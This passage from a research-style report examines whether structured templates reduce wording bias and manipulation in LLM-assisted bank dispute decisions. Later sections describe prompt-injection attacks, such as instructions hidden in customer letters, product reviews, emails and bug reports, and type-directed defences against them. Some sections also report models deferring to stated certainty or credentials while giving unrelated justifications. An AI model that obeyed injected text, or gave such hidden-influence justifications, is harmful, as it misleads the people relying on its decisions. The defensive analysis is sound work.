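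The improvement in actual payouts was smaller. On these 500 complaints, the education gap in the share of payouts fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the status gap fell by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 points. Priest also repeated the comparison on 100 complaints with all the decisions made on one day, but those estimates were too imprecise to confirm the reduction.

Standardisation could close gaps simply by making every complaint so bland that the model can no longer tell a strong case from a weak one. To check for this, Priest edited 200 complaints in two ways. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and the other made the problem the customer's own mistake. The difference in outcome between the two edits measures the model's sensitivity to facts, and standardisation barely changed it.

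| Measure | GPT-4o-mini, as written | GPT-4o-mini, standardised | Jev, as written | Jev, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education gap | +0.031 | +0.002 | +0.008 | −0.007 |
| Age gap | +0.014 | +0.007 | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Average difference between two versions of a complaint | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| Fact sensitivity, relative to the text as written | 100% | 99% | 100% | 102% |

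Jev's results show that a remedy for one system may not work on another. Before standardisation, Jev slightly favoured complaints that sounded older and college-educated. Afterwards it favoured the younger and less educated versions by nearly as much, and the reversal appeared again in the 100-complaint recheck. The rewrites left some traces of the original writer. The assigned persona still accounted for 32% of the variation in vocabulary between versions of a complaint, down from 72%. The audit doesn't establish why the remaining differences pushed Jev the other way.

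Individual decisions became slightly more stable for GPT-4o-mini, possibly by chance, and no more stable for Jev. Priest also tried rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and combining the three decisions. This cut the average difference between versions by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev, but an average of three decisions varies less than a single decision anyway. With a majority vote on payouts, disagreement fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev, at three times the cost.

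### A rewrite is another paraphrase

Canonicalisation makes equivalent descriptions identical, but a style rewrite only makes them similar. Priest's model rewrote each of 36 versions of a complaint separately. Only 799 of the 55,800 standardised texts it produced were word-for-word copies of another. The advising model therefore still received different wording for nearly every version, which could affect its advice.

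A careful rewriter would probably turn the angry letter about the $480 charge into something like "I did not make this charge of $480" and the hesitant one into "I do not believe I made this charge of $480." Both sentences are plain and polite, but they still differ because the rewriter has to preserve how certain the customer was. If the hedge was only a manner of speaking, the rewrite still passes it on to the advising model.

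Priest also estimated what caused Jev's probability of a payout to vary between versions of the same complaint. The writer's assumed age, education, status and location had a consistent effect, but only accounted for about 1.6% of the variation. Another 47% depended on which of the two models had written the rewrites, and 39% came mostly from the incidental wording of individual rewrites. The order of the answer options and random noise made up the remaining 12%. Standardisation aims mainly at the 1.6%, so even removing it completely would leave a customer's outcome nearly as dependent on wording as before. The 47% also suggests that a bank could shift its decisions by changing the model that does the standardising.

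Rewrites sometimes change facts too, although this explains little of the instability. At least one of Priest's two checking models flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts, and both did in 0.2%. In a sample of the 36-style rewrites, removing every version that either checker flagged lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement about payouts only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

Rewriting the input may also affect the people who read it. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared clinicians' decisions on original case descriptions with their decisions on AI-written conversations and summaries of them. It found that clinicians made over 30% more recommendations that patients manage at home when they read summaries, while the models' average recommendations stayed similar. Some of this may be due to details that the summaries left out, but a standardised text could still make the model's advice more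 consistent while changing what the human decision-maker chooses. Priest recommends giving the standardised version only to the automated system and keeping the original for the record and for human review, partly because distress in a letter can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable.

### Free text against a full set of fields

The most important test of a template would present the same cases both as free text and as a complete set of categorical fields, then count how often rewording changes the advice in each format. No published study appears to have done this with language models, though a few come close.

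The closest study is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 medical triage cases. Each model saw every case both as a structured description, with headings such as "About me" and "My situation", and as a message with the same facts in a patient's own style. The models had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

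The models were not consistently more accurate with structured descriptions than with patient-style messages. When they answered with a single letter, they were right for 81.8% of the structured descriptions and 84.4% of the messages. When they answered in prose, they were right for 80.6% of the structured descriptions and 78.7% of the messages. Neither difference is large, and the letter-answer comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of structure, because the structured prompts also asked for an explanation and a confidence score.

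These figures measure accuracy, not consistency. A model could be right equally often in both formats and still be much more sensitive to rewording in one of them. The structured descriptions were mostly prose under headings, without yes/no or multiple-choice entries like those in the $480 template. Keeping the facts the same in both versions also took work. A doctor who reviewed the 60 patient-style messages found that eight had changed the content or the urgency, and the researchers had to replace them.

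*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models on an earlier version of the same cases. Gemma 3 12B scored 81.7% with either kind of input when it answered by choosing a letter.

Layout alone seems to have little effect on consistency. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts written as paragraphs and as bullet points. For a short patient description, the median standard deviation of the recommendations was 0.55 with a paragraph and 0.53 with bullets. A longer description of the same patient reduced it to 0.34 with a paragraph and 0.37 with bullets. If this holds more widely, a template that prompts customers for missing facts may make advice more consistent than one that only rearranges what they wrote.

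*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested a fixed format for the answer rather than the input, and found that it made little difference. Eight models decided cases with and without emotional stories, answering either in a fixed format or in free text. The stories shifted outcomes by −0.5% with the fixed format and −0.8% with free text, and either shift could be due to chance. Because the stories had almost no effect even with free text, the experiment can't show whether a fixed format would reduce a larger effect.

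In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, Maliha and Kabir (2026) turned 1,190 heart patients' records into both a list of labelled values and a paragraph of clinical prose. They could have compared how GPT and Gemini performed on each format, but they tested them only on the prose and used the structured data for conventional statistical models.

Reasoning can fill part of this gap in the evidence. The reason canonicalisation worked on probabilities applies to any model and any number of fields, as long as the entries are identical. We still don't know how often two letters about the same facts produce the same entries.

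Total disagreement is (1 − *e*)*r* + *ed*, where *r* is the repeat baseline, *e* is the probability that two letters about the same facts produce different records, and *d* is the rate at which the advice disagrees when they do. If *r* is 7%, *d* is 40% and one pair of letters in ten produces different records, total disagreement is 10.3%, not far above the baseline. But small errors add up across fields. If each of six fields independently has a 5% chance of differing, *e* is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, and total disagreement rises to about 16%. These rates are invented, but a bank could measure its own by running pairs of reworded letters through its extractor.

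Extraction errors can be common even with tidy text. To check their paragraphs, Maliha and Kabir had a model extract the values, then compared them with the original records. On average, 94.6% of fields matched, but every field matched for only 45.3% of patients. Some errors may have come from writing the paragraphs and others from reading them. Customers' letters will be less complete than these paragraphs, which a model wrote under instructions to include every value.

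The design of the fields also affects the result. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found that the entries a model takes from hospital discharge summaries depend on the field definitions, the size of the model and, for some secondary labels, the wording of the extraction prompt. In medical records, it matters whether a field distinguishes a condition that the note rules out from one that it doesn't mention. The $480 template's yes/no field for whether the card stayed in the customer's possession has no option for "not mentioned", so an extractor has to guess whenever a letter doesn't mention the card.

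## Can the template's own format change the answer?

If two letters about the $480 charge lead to the same six entries, the model that advises on the refund can't favour one customer for the way she writes. But it still reads wording that the bank chose. The bank called one claim type "charge not made by the customer" rather than "fraud", listed it first, and offered three options for evidence rather than five. Different choices might have changed the model's advice on both disputes.

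A template still frames each case, but it uses the same frame for everybody. Researchers can measure the effect of that frame by keeping the cases the same and changing the template. They have mostly varied one element at a time, often on quiz questions rather than decisions.

### The names of fields and options

The best evidence on labels comes from experiments on judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. A judge reads a text and picks a label from a short fixed list. An extractor that fills in a categorical field does much the same job, so these experiments suggest how much the wording of a field's definition could affect the entry.

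In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, showing each item unchanged under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". They measured each judge's repeat baseline and subtracted it.

| Task | Possible answers | Extra disagreement from rewording the instruction |
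|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Pick the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Judges from one vendor tend to make similar mistakes, so the researchers grouped them by vendor before testing these averages. Only the first two averages were then clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect the researchers had decided to treat as meaningful. The size of the drop also varied a lot between judges. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points and Llama 3 8B lost 33.2. The set included no OpenAI models and leaned towards small and mid-sized ones, so a bank using a stronger model might see a smaller effect.

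Labels affect people too. *Response Alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990) describes a survey that asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale starting at "not at all successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose an equivalent value, from −5 to 0. People took "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it was labelled 0, but failure when it was labelled −5.

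The numbers also influenced people who read the answers. In a related experiment, readers saw a student's rating of his own academic success and guessed how often he had failed an exam. They guessed twice as many failures for a −4 on one scale as for a 2 on the other, although these positions are only one step apart. A bank employee who reads a completed template could make the same kind of inference.

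In the $480 template, renaming the first claim type to "fraud" could deter a customer who suspects that her husband made the charge. It could also lead the model to treat the lack of a police report as evidence against her.

### The order of the options

Language models that compare two candidates have tended to favour whichever comes first. In research summarised by Bellibatlu and colleagues, this preference was stable within each model and strongest when the candidates were close in quality. If the same holds for claim types, the order in which the template lists them would matter most in disputes that could fit two types.

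Tests can easily miss this effect. An early version of JudgeSense always put the correct candidate first, so a judge could get a perfect consistency score by answering "A" every time. Most judges got that score, but it didn't measure their judgement. The rebuilt version shows every pair in both orders, and the typical judge now picks "A" about half the time, as it should. Order may therefore be a minor problem for many current models, as it was for Jev in Priest's audit of complaints.

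A customer filling in the form on her phone may stop at the first option that roughly fits. If she has forgotten about a subscription, she will probably choose "charge not made by the customer" before she gets to anything about renewals. Moving that option to the bottom might change her entry, and therefore the claim the model receives.

### The width of the categories

Coherence was the least stable task in JudgeSense partly because it had five possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect of rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the original disagreements were between adjacent ratings.

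A two-value field can hide instability, which weakens the apparent case for wide categories. If a judge goes from a confident "yes" to a hesitant one, the entry doesn't change. When a case does cross the boundary, the entry changes completely. A bank that rates evidence as "weak" or "strong" would see fewer changes than one that uses five grades, but each change would matter more to the customer.

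People also infer what is normal from the range of the categories. In an experiment that Schwarz and Hippler report, one group reported their daily television viewing on a scale from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". Another group's scale ran from "up to two and a half hours" to more than four and a half. In the first group, 16.2% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second. People don't remember every evening of television, so they estimate, assuming that the middle of the scale is typical. According to *Response scales*, the original report of this research, people given the lower scale also thought that the average person watched less.

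That experiment had only 132 participants, but a larger one found the same pattern. In *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys*, Wright, Wolff and colleagues (2022) randomly gave 641 people in the US one of two scales for how often they washed their hands. On the scale with more low options, 42% reported washing them seven or more times, compared with 68% on the scale with more high options. The scales had no detectable effect on answers to the attitude questions that followed.

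Replacing the categories with words such as "frequently" doesn't solve the problem. In survey data from 30 countries, Wright and colleagues found that the same word meant more frequent handwashing in countries where people washed their hands more. For well-defined events, the researchers prefer asking for a number, although people's memories may not be that precise.

The $480 template takes the days since the charge as a number, which the bank can check. The risk is greater when the customer has to estimate the number, such as how many times she contacted the merchant. If the options were "0, 1, 2, 3 or more", a customer who vaguely remembers several calls might report fewer than if the options went up to 20.

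### Splitting one category and leaving another whole

Suppose the bank uses a shorter list of claim types, with only "unauthorised charge" and "service dispute". It then splits the first into "card lost or stolen", "card details used without the card" and "card used by someone I know without permission", while leaving "service dispute" whole. The disputes haven't changed, but three of the four options now concern unauthorised charges.

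A template's list of explanations could change how likely people think each one is. Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found that people assigning probabilities to a list of events lean towards giving each an equal share. The proposed reason is that they start by treating the events as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know.

Suppose the evidence puts the probability of an unauthorised charge at *p*, and *k* of the *n* options on the list are kinds of unauthorised charge. If the person gives weight *w* to equal shares for each option and the rest to the evidence, the judged probability is *w*(*k*/*n*) + (1 − *w*)*p*. Let *p* be 50% and *w* be 0.4. With the original two options, the judged probability is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 50%. After the split, three of the four options are kinds of unauthorised charge, and it rises to 0.4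 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 60%. The weight is invented, but if the bank refunds automatically above 55%, the new menu would trigger a refund that the old one would not.

In this research, people judged probabilities, so it applies most directly to bank staff who assess what probably happened. It may also apply to a model that returns a probability for each option, as Jev does, but the bank would have to test that. It applies less to a customer who knows whether her parcel arrived.

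The split could also push customers who are unsure what happened towards choosing an unauthorised charge, because a list with three kinds suggests that the bank mainly deals with those. The customer in the $480 case would also have to say how somebody made the charge, which she doesn't know. Two people in her position could guess differently and end up with different records, so the longer list brings back some of the inconsistency that the template was supposed to remove.

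But splitting a category can also prompt a customer to mention a relevant fact. The option about someone the customer knows might remind her of the nephew who kept her card number. Schwarz and Hippler report that people are more likely to choose an answer from a list than to think of it themselves, and that they rarely give an answer that isn't listed, even when "other" is an option. A single "service dispute" option doesn't remind a customer that her goods arrived late.

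### Defaults and missing answers

Suppose the evidence field defaults to "none". If a customer skips it, her record will match that of someone who looked for evidence and found nothing. The model can't tell them apart and may count the lack of evidence against both. Leaving the field empty and requiring a choice would avoid this, but a customer in a hurry may pick anything to reach the next page.

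An "unknown" option lets people say they don't know, but some people who could have answered also choose it. Schwarz and Hippler found that people choose "don't know" or "no opinion" more often when a survey offers it, and more often still when a separate question first asks whether they have an opinion. In one of their experiments, everyone who said no to that first question had expected a harder question to follow, and they all gave an opinion when the interviewer asked for one. A bank that begins with "Do you have enough information to say where your card was?" might lose answers that customers could have given.

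The bank also has to decide whether to leave a missing answer blank, write "unknown", write "not asked", or drop the field. A model might treat "unknown" as a sign that the customer is being evasive, or treat an absent field as meaning that the card was in her purse. "Not asked" is the clearest option when it is true, because it shows that the bank didn't ask, rather than that the customer didn't answer. Most research on format uses complete questions, so it offers little guidance here.

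### Field order and layout

Field order can matter because most language models process text from beginning to end. When the model processes "card in the customer's possession: yes", its internal representation of those words can draw on the fields above but not on those below. If the record started with a count of the customer's past disputes, the model would process every later entry with that number in context. Order affects people for a different reason. A customer who has just said where her card was may already be thinking about theft when she reaches the claim types.

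The bank can also send the same six entries as a sentence, a table or JSON. JSON is a text format that puts each field name next to its value. In a table, the names may appear only once, at the top, so the model has to infer from its position that the third value in a row is the number of days.

Tiny differences in layout can change a model's answers. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, presented each question in eight versions that differed only in spacing and the capitalisation of headings such as "Question:". Depending on the prompting method, GPT-4o gave more than one answer across versions for 4% to 8% of commonsense questions and 17% to 28% of law questions. With 32 versions that also varied indentation and lists, the figure for commonsense questions was 15%.

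These figures need some care because more versions give a model more chances to change its answer, and the researchers didn't measure how often the models changed their answers when the format stayed the same. They did measure this for the three people who answered true-or-false questions in all eight formats. Across formats, the participants gave inconsistent answers to 0%, 1.3% and 16.3% of the questions. The third was even less consistent when the format stayed the same (23.8%), so the cause was probably inattention. GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers to between 0% and 6% of this set, which is not obviously worse than the people's results. Its answers were less stable when it was less confident, so layout probably matters most in borderline disputes.

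The three formatting features that Kang and colleagues varied had almost equal effects on average, and which one mattered most depended on the task, the model and the prompting method. A bank therefore can't stop the template's format from affecting the answer just by avoiding one bad formatting habit.

Larger models are less sensitive to format. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) varied punctuation, spacing, capitals and the style of option labels (letters, numbers or Roman numerals). The average accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, the gap still reached 8 to 10 points for the two larger models.

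Changing the file type can have a bigger effect. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tested systems that extract evidence from documents and then make a decision. Switching between formats changed the extracted evidence in about 25% of cases, and accuracy fell by up to 56%. CSV, a plain-text table with commas between the values, often caused problems, though the worst format varied by system.

Putting many cases into one prompt may also matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. The model's agreement with itself on coherence ratings was 99.8% when run directly and 68.4% through the program. The program also controlled settings that they couldn't see, so batching may not be the cause. But a bank that tests its template on single disputes and then processes disputes in bulk can't rely on the test.

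Format still seems to matter less than wording. *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* tested agents built on ten models and found that paraphrases and synonyms changed final answers about 20 percentage points more often than formatting and reordering of similar severity. The questions were mathematical problems and factual puzzles, but the result favours a template over free text even if the template's format isn't neutral.

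### Do the models change their minds, or do the scores change?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method. Researchers often score a multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, or by searching its output for an exact string. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have expressed the right answer in another form.

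In one study, researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points when they scored the model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. The standard deviation was only 0.5 points when another model read Gemma's written answers and judged whether they were correct.

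Seleznyov and colleagues also found that the scoring method matters, but in the opposite direction. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points when they looked for an exact match in the written answer and about 1.5 when they compared probabilities. One possible reason is that they first showed the model two solved examples in the same format. Neither scoring method is reliable by default, and a large format effect under only one of them is weak evidence that the model's decisions have changed.

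Even when a model's overall accuracy is steady across templates, its individual answers can change. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of answers, and only 73% of questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates. On a set of very hard science questions, it was 52%. They treat the 73% as a sign of stability, which is reasonable for comparing models but less reassuring for a customer whose refund depends on the choice of template.

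Scoring problems can also affect customers directly. If the bank's software looks for the word "APPROVE" and the model writes "refund recommended", the software may send the dispute to a queue or treat it as a refusal. The customer then waits for her money even though the two answers mean the same thing.

### The same error for every customer

With free text, errors due to wording differ from one customer to the next, so staff who compare similar cases can notice them.

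Now suppose 1,000 customers with equally good claims use a template that removes those differences, but the label on its evidence field makes the model slightly too likely to reject claims, lowering everyone's chance of a refund by 5 percentage points. The bank treats the customers alike, but about 50 of them lose refunds they would otherwise have received. If the bank tests the template by rewording the customers' letters and the entries stay the same, it will find no problem. Comparing customers won't reveal the problem either, because the label affects all of them equally.

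An error like this can also affect some people more than others. If the bank replaced "card in the customer's possession" with "card not in the customer's possession", a customer who still had her card would have to answer "no". People who read quickly, or in a second language, would get this wrong more often, and their records would contradict their claims.

Bellibatlu and colleagues made a similar mistake in their first version. One instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other instructions. As a result, judges that answered correctly both times appeared to contradict themselves. The researchers realised the instruction was at fault when they saw that the rate of contradictions was almost the same for every model. A bank with one model and one template cannot make this comparison.

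A company can compare formats by running resolved disputes through several versions of the template, with the options renamed, reordered or split. It could also use several versions permanently and take a majority vote. When Seleznyov and colleagues did this with formats, the gap between the best and worst results fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Each additional format required an extra model call. But voting only reduces errors that differ between versions. If every version leads the model to count a missing police report against the customer, the majority answer will contain the same error.

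## Which kinds of manipulation does a template block?

The bank writes the template's labels, but the customer chooses every word of her letter. She can sound distressed, insist that she is certain, dwell on the facts that help her, mention that she is a lawyer, or write four pages. She can also attempt prompt injection, which means putting text in the input data so that the model follows it as an instruction.

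If every field is a number, a yes/no answer or a choice from a list, none of this text reaches the model that advises on the refund. The text can still affect an extractor, and a customer can still enter a false value in any field that nobody checks.

### Tone, certainty, emphasis, credentials and length

Limiting a model to fixed answers doesn't protect it from the tone of what it reads. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested Jev and seven other models of its kind. The models compared pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, one clearer than the other. A typical model picked the clearer answer 99% of the time. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote that answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the figure fell to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026 were about as sensitive to tone. An angry letter could therefore change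 an extractor's entries too.

Tone may not explain the whole fall, because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a smaller change, adding one emotional sentence before a question and leaving the question unchanged. The accuracy of their three models barely changed on maths and medical questions but varied more on questions about social situations, which are probably closer to a dispute between a customer and a shop.

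Insisting on being right can make a model more likely to blame the user. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 personal conflicts described on Reddit. Adding a sentence in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. In the sycophancy experiments, by contrast, models agreed more with users who were more certain, so a customer can't easily predict whether her confidence will help or hurt her.

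These cues had a small effect overall. Persuasive additions of all kinds changed 10.8% of verdicts, compared with 8.3% when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%. A completed template has no narrator, so it removes this larger influence too.

Selective emphasis is harder to block. In a letter, a customer can leave out an awkward fact without lying. If the template has a field for that fact, she has to admit it, lie or leave the field blank. This only works for facts the designer thought to include, and somebody still has to decide what to enter when the evidence is mixed.

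Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested that choice on 150 claims with mixed evidence. The permitted verdicts included "conflicting", and the prompt explained when to use it and gave three examples. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models still picked one side in 21% to 48% of cases. When the prompt only named the options, they did so in 59% to 64%. When asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. A bank could therefore try giving its extractor separate fields for evidence supporting the claim and evidence against it.

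Credentials can affect a verdict without appearing in the explanation. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's work, but the models justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness. Bank staff who read such an explanation wouldn't learn that the customer's profession had counted. A template with no field for her profession leaves it out of the input. The "document" option under evidence is still a weak point, because it treats a boarding pass and an irrelevant receipt alike.

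The effect of length has changed over time. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five of their 2026 language models penalised it when it was added to the better answer. A rambling letter may now hurt an honest customer. A template with six entries keeps submissions about the same length for everyone.

The table assumes that the advising model reads only the completed fields.

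| Means of influence | Number | Yes/no | Choice from a list | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotive wording | blocked | blocked | blocked | tone can affect an extractor's entries |
| Asserted certainty | blocked | blocked, along with real doubt | blocked; an "unsure" option keeps real doubt | a customer can overstate what she knows |
| Selective emphasis | partly blocked | partly blocked | partly blocked; mixed evidence may get a one-sided label | facts that have no field |
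| Irrelevant credentials | blocked | blocked | blocked | weak evidence that fits a strong category |
| Length | blocked | blocked | blocked | fields that accept any number of entries |
| Prompt injection | blocked, if the range is limited | blocked | blocked, if the designer wrote the options | injected text can make an extractor enter a false value |

If a template includes even one free-text box, all six kinds of manipulation become possible again. Developers sometimes insert a customer's text into a prompt and convert special characters in it to harmless codes, a standard precaution on websites. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) found that this conversion doesn't reliably stop prompt injection and that the choice of model matters more. GPT-4.1 mini followed the injected instruction in the great majority of trials, with or without the conversion, while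 Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did.

### Passing on only typed values

The strongest evidence that fields can stop prompt injection comes from *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as buying a product or editing a file. Its method gives the untrusted text to a model that can't choose any actions, and leaves those choices to a second model that has no access to the text.

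Earlier versions of this design let the acting model handle the reading model's output but not read it. That is safe, but useless when the right action depends on what the text says. Jacob and colleagues allow the reading model to pass on four types of value: integers, decimals, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. A single number or yes/no value can't express a command. The designer writes and checks every option on the list in advance, so an attacker can't add one. The reading model may return several values at once, but the designer limits how many, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

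The experiment used a protected and an unprotected agent for each of three tasks. It measured how often the agents completed the task without an attack, and how often an injection worked.

| Task | Completed, unprotected | Completed, protected | Injection success, unprotected | Injection success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
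| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zero attack success rates follow from the design, since the acting model never receives the attacker's text, so the measurements mainly confirm that the implementation was correct. The experiment's new information is the size of the design's drawbacks, which were negligible in two tasks and large in the third.

In the shopping task, an agent running on GPT-4o had to buy a product matching a request. The attacker hid an instruction in a customer review to steer the agent away from the right product. In the protected version, the reading model turned each review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The acting model saw the median of each score and the number of reviews.

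Reducing the reviews to two numbers probably didn't hurt the agent's performance because the agent needed little from them. The test scored purchases against the requested features and price, and the researchers had generated the reviews themselves because the original test had none. The same reduction could do more harm in a shop where a kettle's leak is mentioned only in the reviews.

In the **scheduling** task, the agent emailed another person to arrange a meeting time, and a malicious correspondent tried to extract private details from the user's calendar. The reading model converted the emails into a list of suggested times, chosen from fixed slots. It put the meeting description in a sealed package, which software could copy into the calendar without showing it to the acting model. Success meant finding a time when both people were free. All the agent needs from an email for that is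 a slot such as Friday at 15:00, whether the wording is polite or rude.

GPT-5.2 had to fix real software bugs from users' written reports, to which the attacker had added an instruction to create an unrelated file. The model that read each report could pass on the type of bug, the expected difficulty of the repair, and the files and line numbers of code that looked relevant. Another model used these values to write three repair plans. A judge that had seen the original report then chose the best plan, but could return only its number.

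Even with this elaborate arrangement, the agent fixed 81 of the 180 bugs, compared with 123 when it could read the reports. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the role of ordinary language in these reports. "Incorrect conditional logic" and a range of line numbers show where the fault may be, but not what the user expected the program to do. The researchers also needed considerable testing to choose the fields.

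A dispute over a wrong amount resembles the scheduling task, because the charged amount and the agreed amount may be enough to decide it. The dispute involving the nephew is more like a bug report, because the template has no field for the fact that decides it. A bank that used only the six fields would block injection but would decide some of these cases wrongly.

### A permitted value can still be false

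Typed fields limit how much an untrusted text can convey. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks types of value by this capacity. A yes/no value carries at most one bit of information, a fixed list carries a limited amount, and free text has no limit. In the $480 template, the four fields other than amount and days have 4, 2, 3 and 4 options, which gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 possible combinations, or about 6.6 bits. Once the bank has taken the amount and date from its own ledger, a letter can only produce one of 96 records, however it is worded.

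But the customer may need only one of them, since the refund decision is itself a yes or a no, and a single false entry can change it.

Hidden text in a customer's letter could make the extractor enter "police report" under evidence when there is no report. The advising model would then receive no instruction, only a false but permitted value in the right field. The customer could get the same result more simply by writing that she had filed a report.

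The method therefore guarantees that no instruction gets through, but not that the values are true. Jacob and colleagues say that it does not prevent misinformation or deception, and that an attacker could get the reading model to pass on misleading values. In the shopping task, suppose five reviews have support scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0, with the 0 from a malicious review. The median is still 8. If three of the five reviews are malicious and score 0, the median is 0, and the agent may reject a good product without receiving an instruction.

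Fields can still limit the damage if the system processes each case separately. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a recruitment system in which an isolated model converts each résumé into fixed entries, such as years of experience. A dishonest applicant can still improve her own ranking, but she can't insert an instruction to reject her competitors. Similarly, a merchant's response to one dispute couldn't affect the bank's advice on another.

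Job applicants who hide text in their résumés mostly use the kind of manipulation that fields let through. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for text hidden from human readers, such as white letters on a white page, and found it in about 1%. More than 90% of those résumés contained no hidden instructions, only hidden professional content such as lists of skills. The paper suggests that screening software often sorts résumés into fields, which would discard a command but keep a skill. It didn't measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job, and some applicants were hiding such text before language models became common in screening.

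False values can also appear without an attacker. *PhantomFill* (2026) asked models to fill in fields that the input gave them no basis for answering. The open model Gemma 4 E4B invented entries 92% of the time, even though the form let it choose "insufficient evidence" or leave some fields empty. A required evidence field could likewise lead the bank's extractor to enter a document that the customer never mentioned.

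A field with a wrong value can be as useless as no field. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested records that one AI agent passes to another, including a typed list of what the second agent may disclose. When the researchers reversed the list's meaning, the second agent leaked about as much as it did with no such list. Software that checks the format would accept the reversed list, just as it would accept "police report" from a customer who never went to the police. To catch the false entry, the bank would have to ask for a copy of the report or check with the police.

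## What is lost when a case is reduced to fields?

A template that blocks hidden instructions can also block relevant facts, which is why the software agent repaired fewer bugs once it could no longer read users' reports. In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell showed that an ideal decision maker can never gain from a coarser version of the same information.

A bank that has a customer's letter could fill in the six fields itself, ignore the rest of the letter, and make the same decision it would have made from the template. Having the letter therefore can't make the bank's decisions worse, and sometimes it makes them better.

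Suppose 100 disputes produce the same six entries, but in 10 of them the customer had lent her card to a relative and has no right to a refund. A bank that sees only the template has to treat all 100 alike, so if it pays them all, it makes 10 mistakes. An ideal reader of the customers' letters would avoid those mistakes if all 10 letters mentioned lending the card.

Unlike an ideal reader, a real model may refuse valid claims because of how customers phrased them. If it refuses 15 for this reason, the bank makes fewer mistakes with the template. Apart from saving reading time, a template can improve decisions only if the reader misuses the detail in the letters or the template changes what people report.

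People may report more with a template, because it can ask for a delivery date that a customer would have left out. The completed template is then no longer a coarser version of her letter, since each contains something the other lacks. Blackwell also proved that when neither source can be derived from the other in this way, neither is better for every decision. But people may report less accurately once they have seen the categories.

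### When is losing detail worth it?

A hypothetical example shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose the bank's system scores the strength of each claim in points, and a thorough investigation would reveal the correct score. Squared error is the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over all claims.

With free text, a customer's wording moves her score up or down by 0.4 points, which adds 0.16 (0.4²) to the squared error. The template removes this effect, but it also leaves out context that would have moved the score up or down by 0.3 points, which adds 0.09. The squared error is therefore 0.07 lower with the template.

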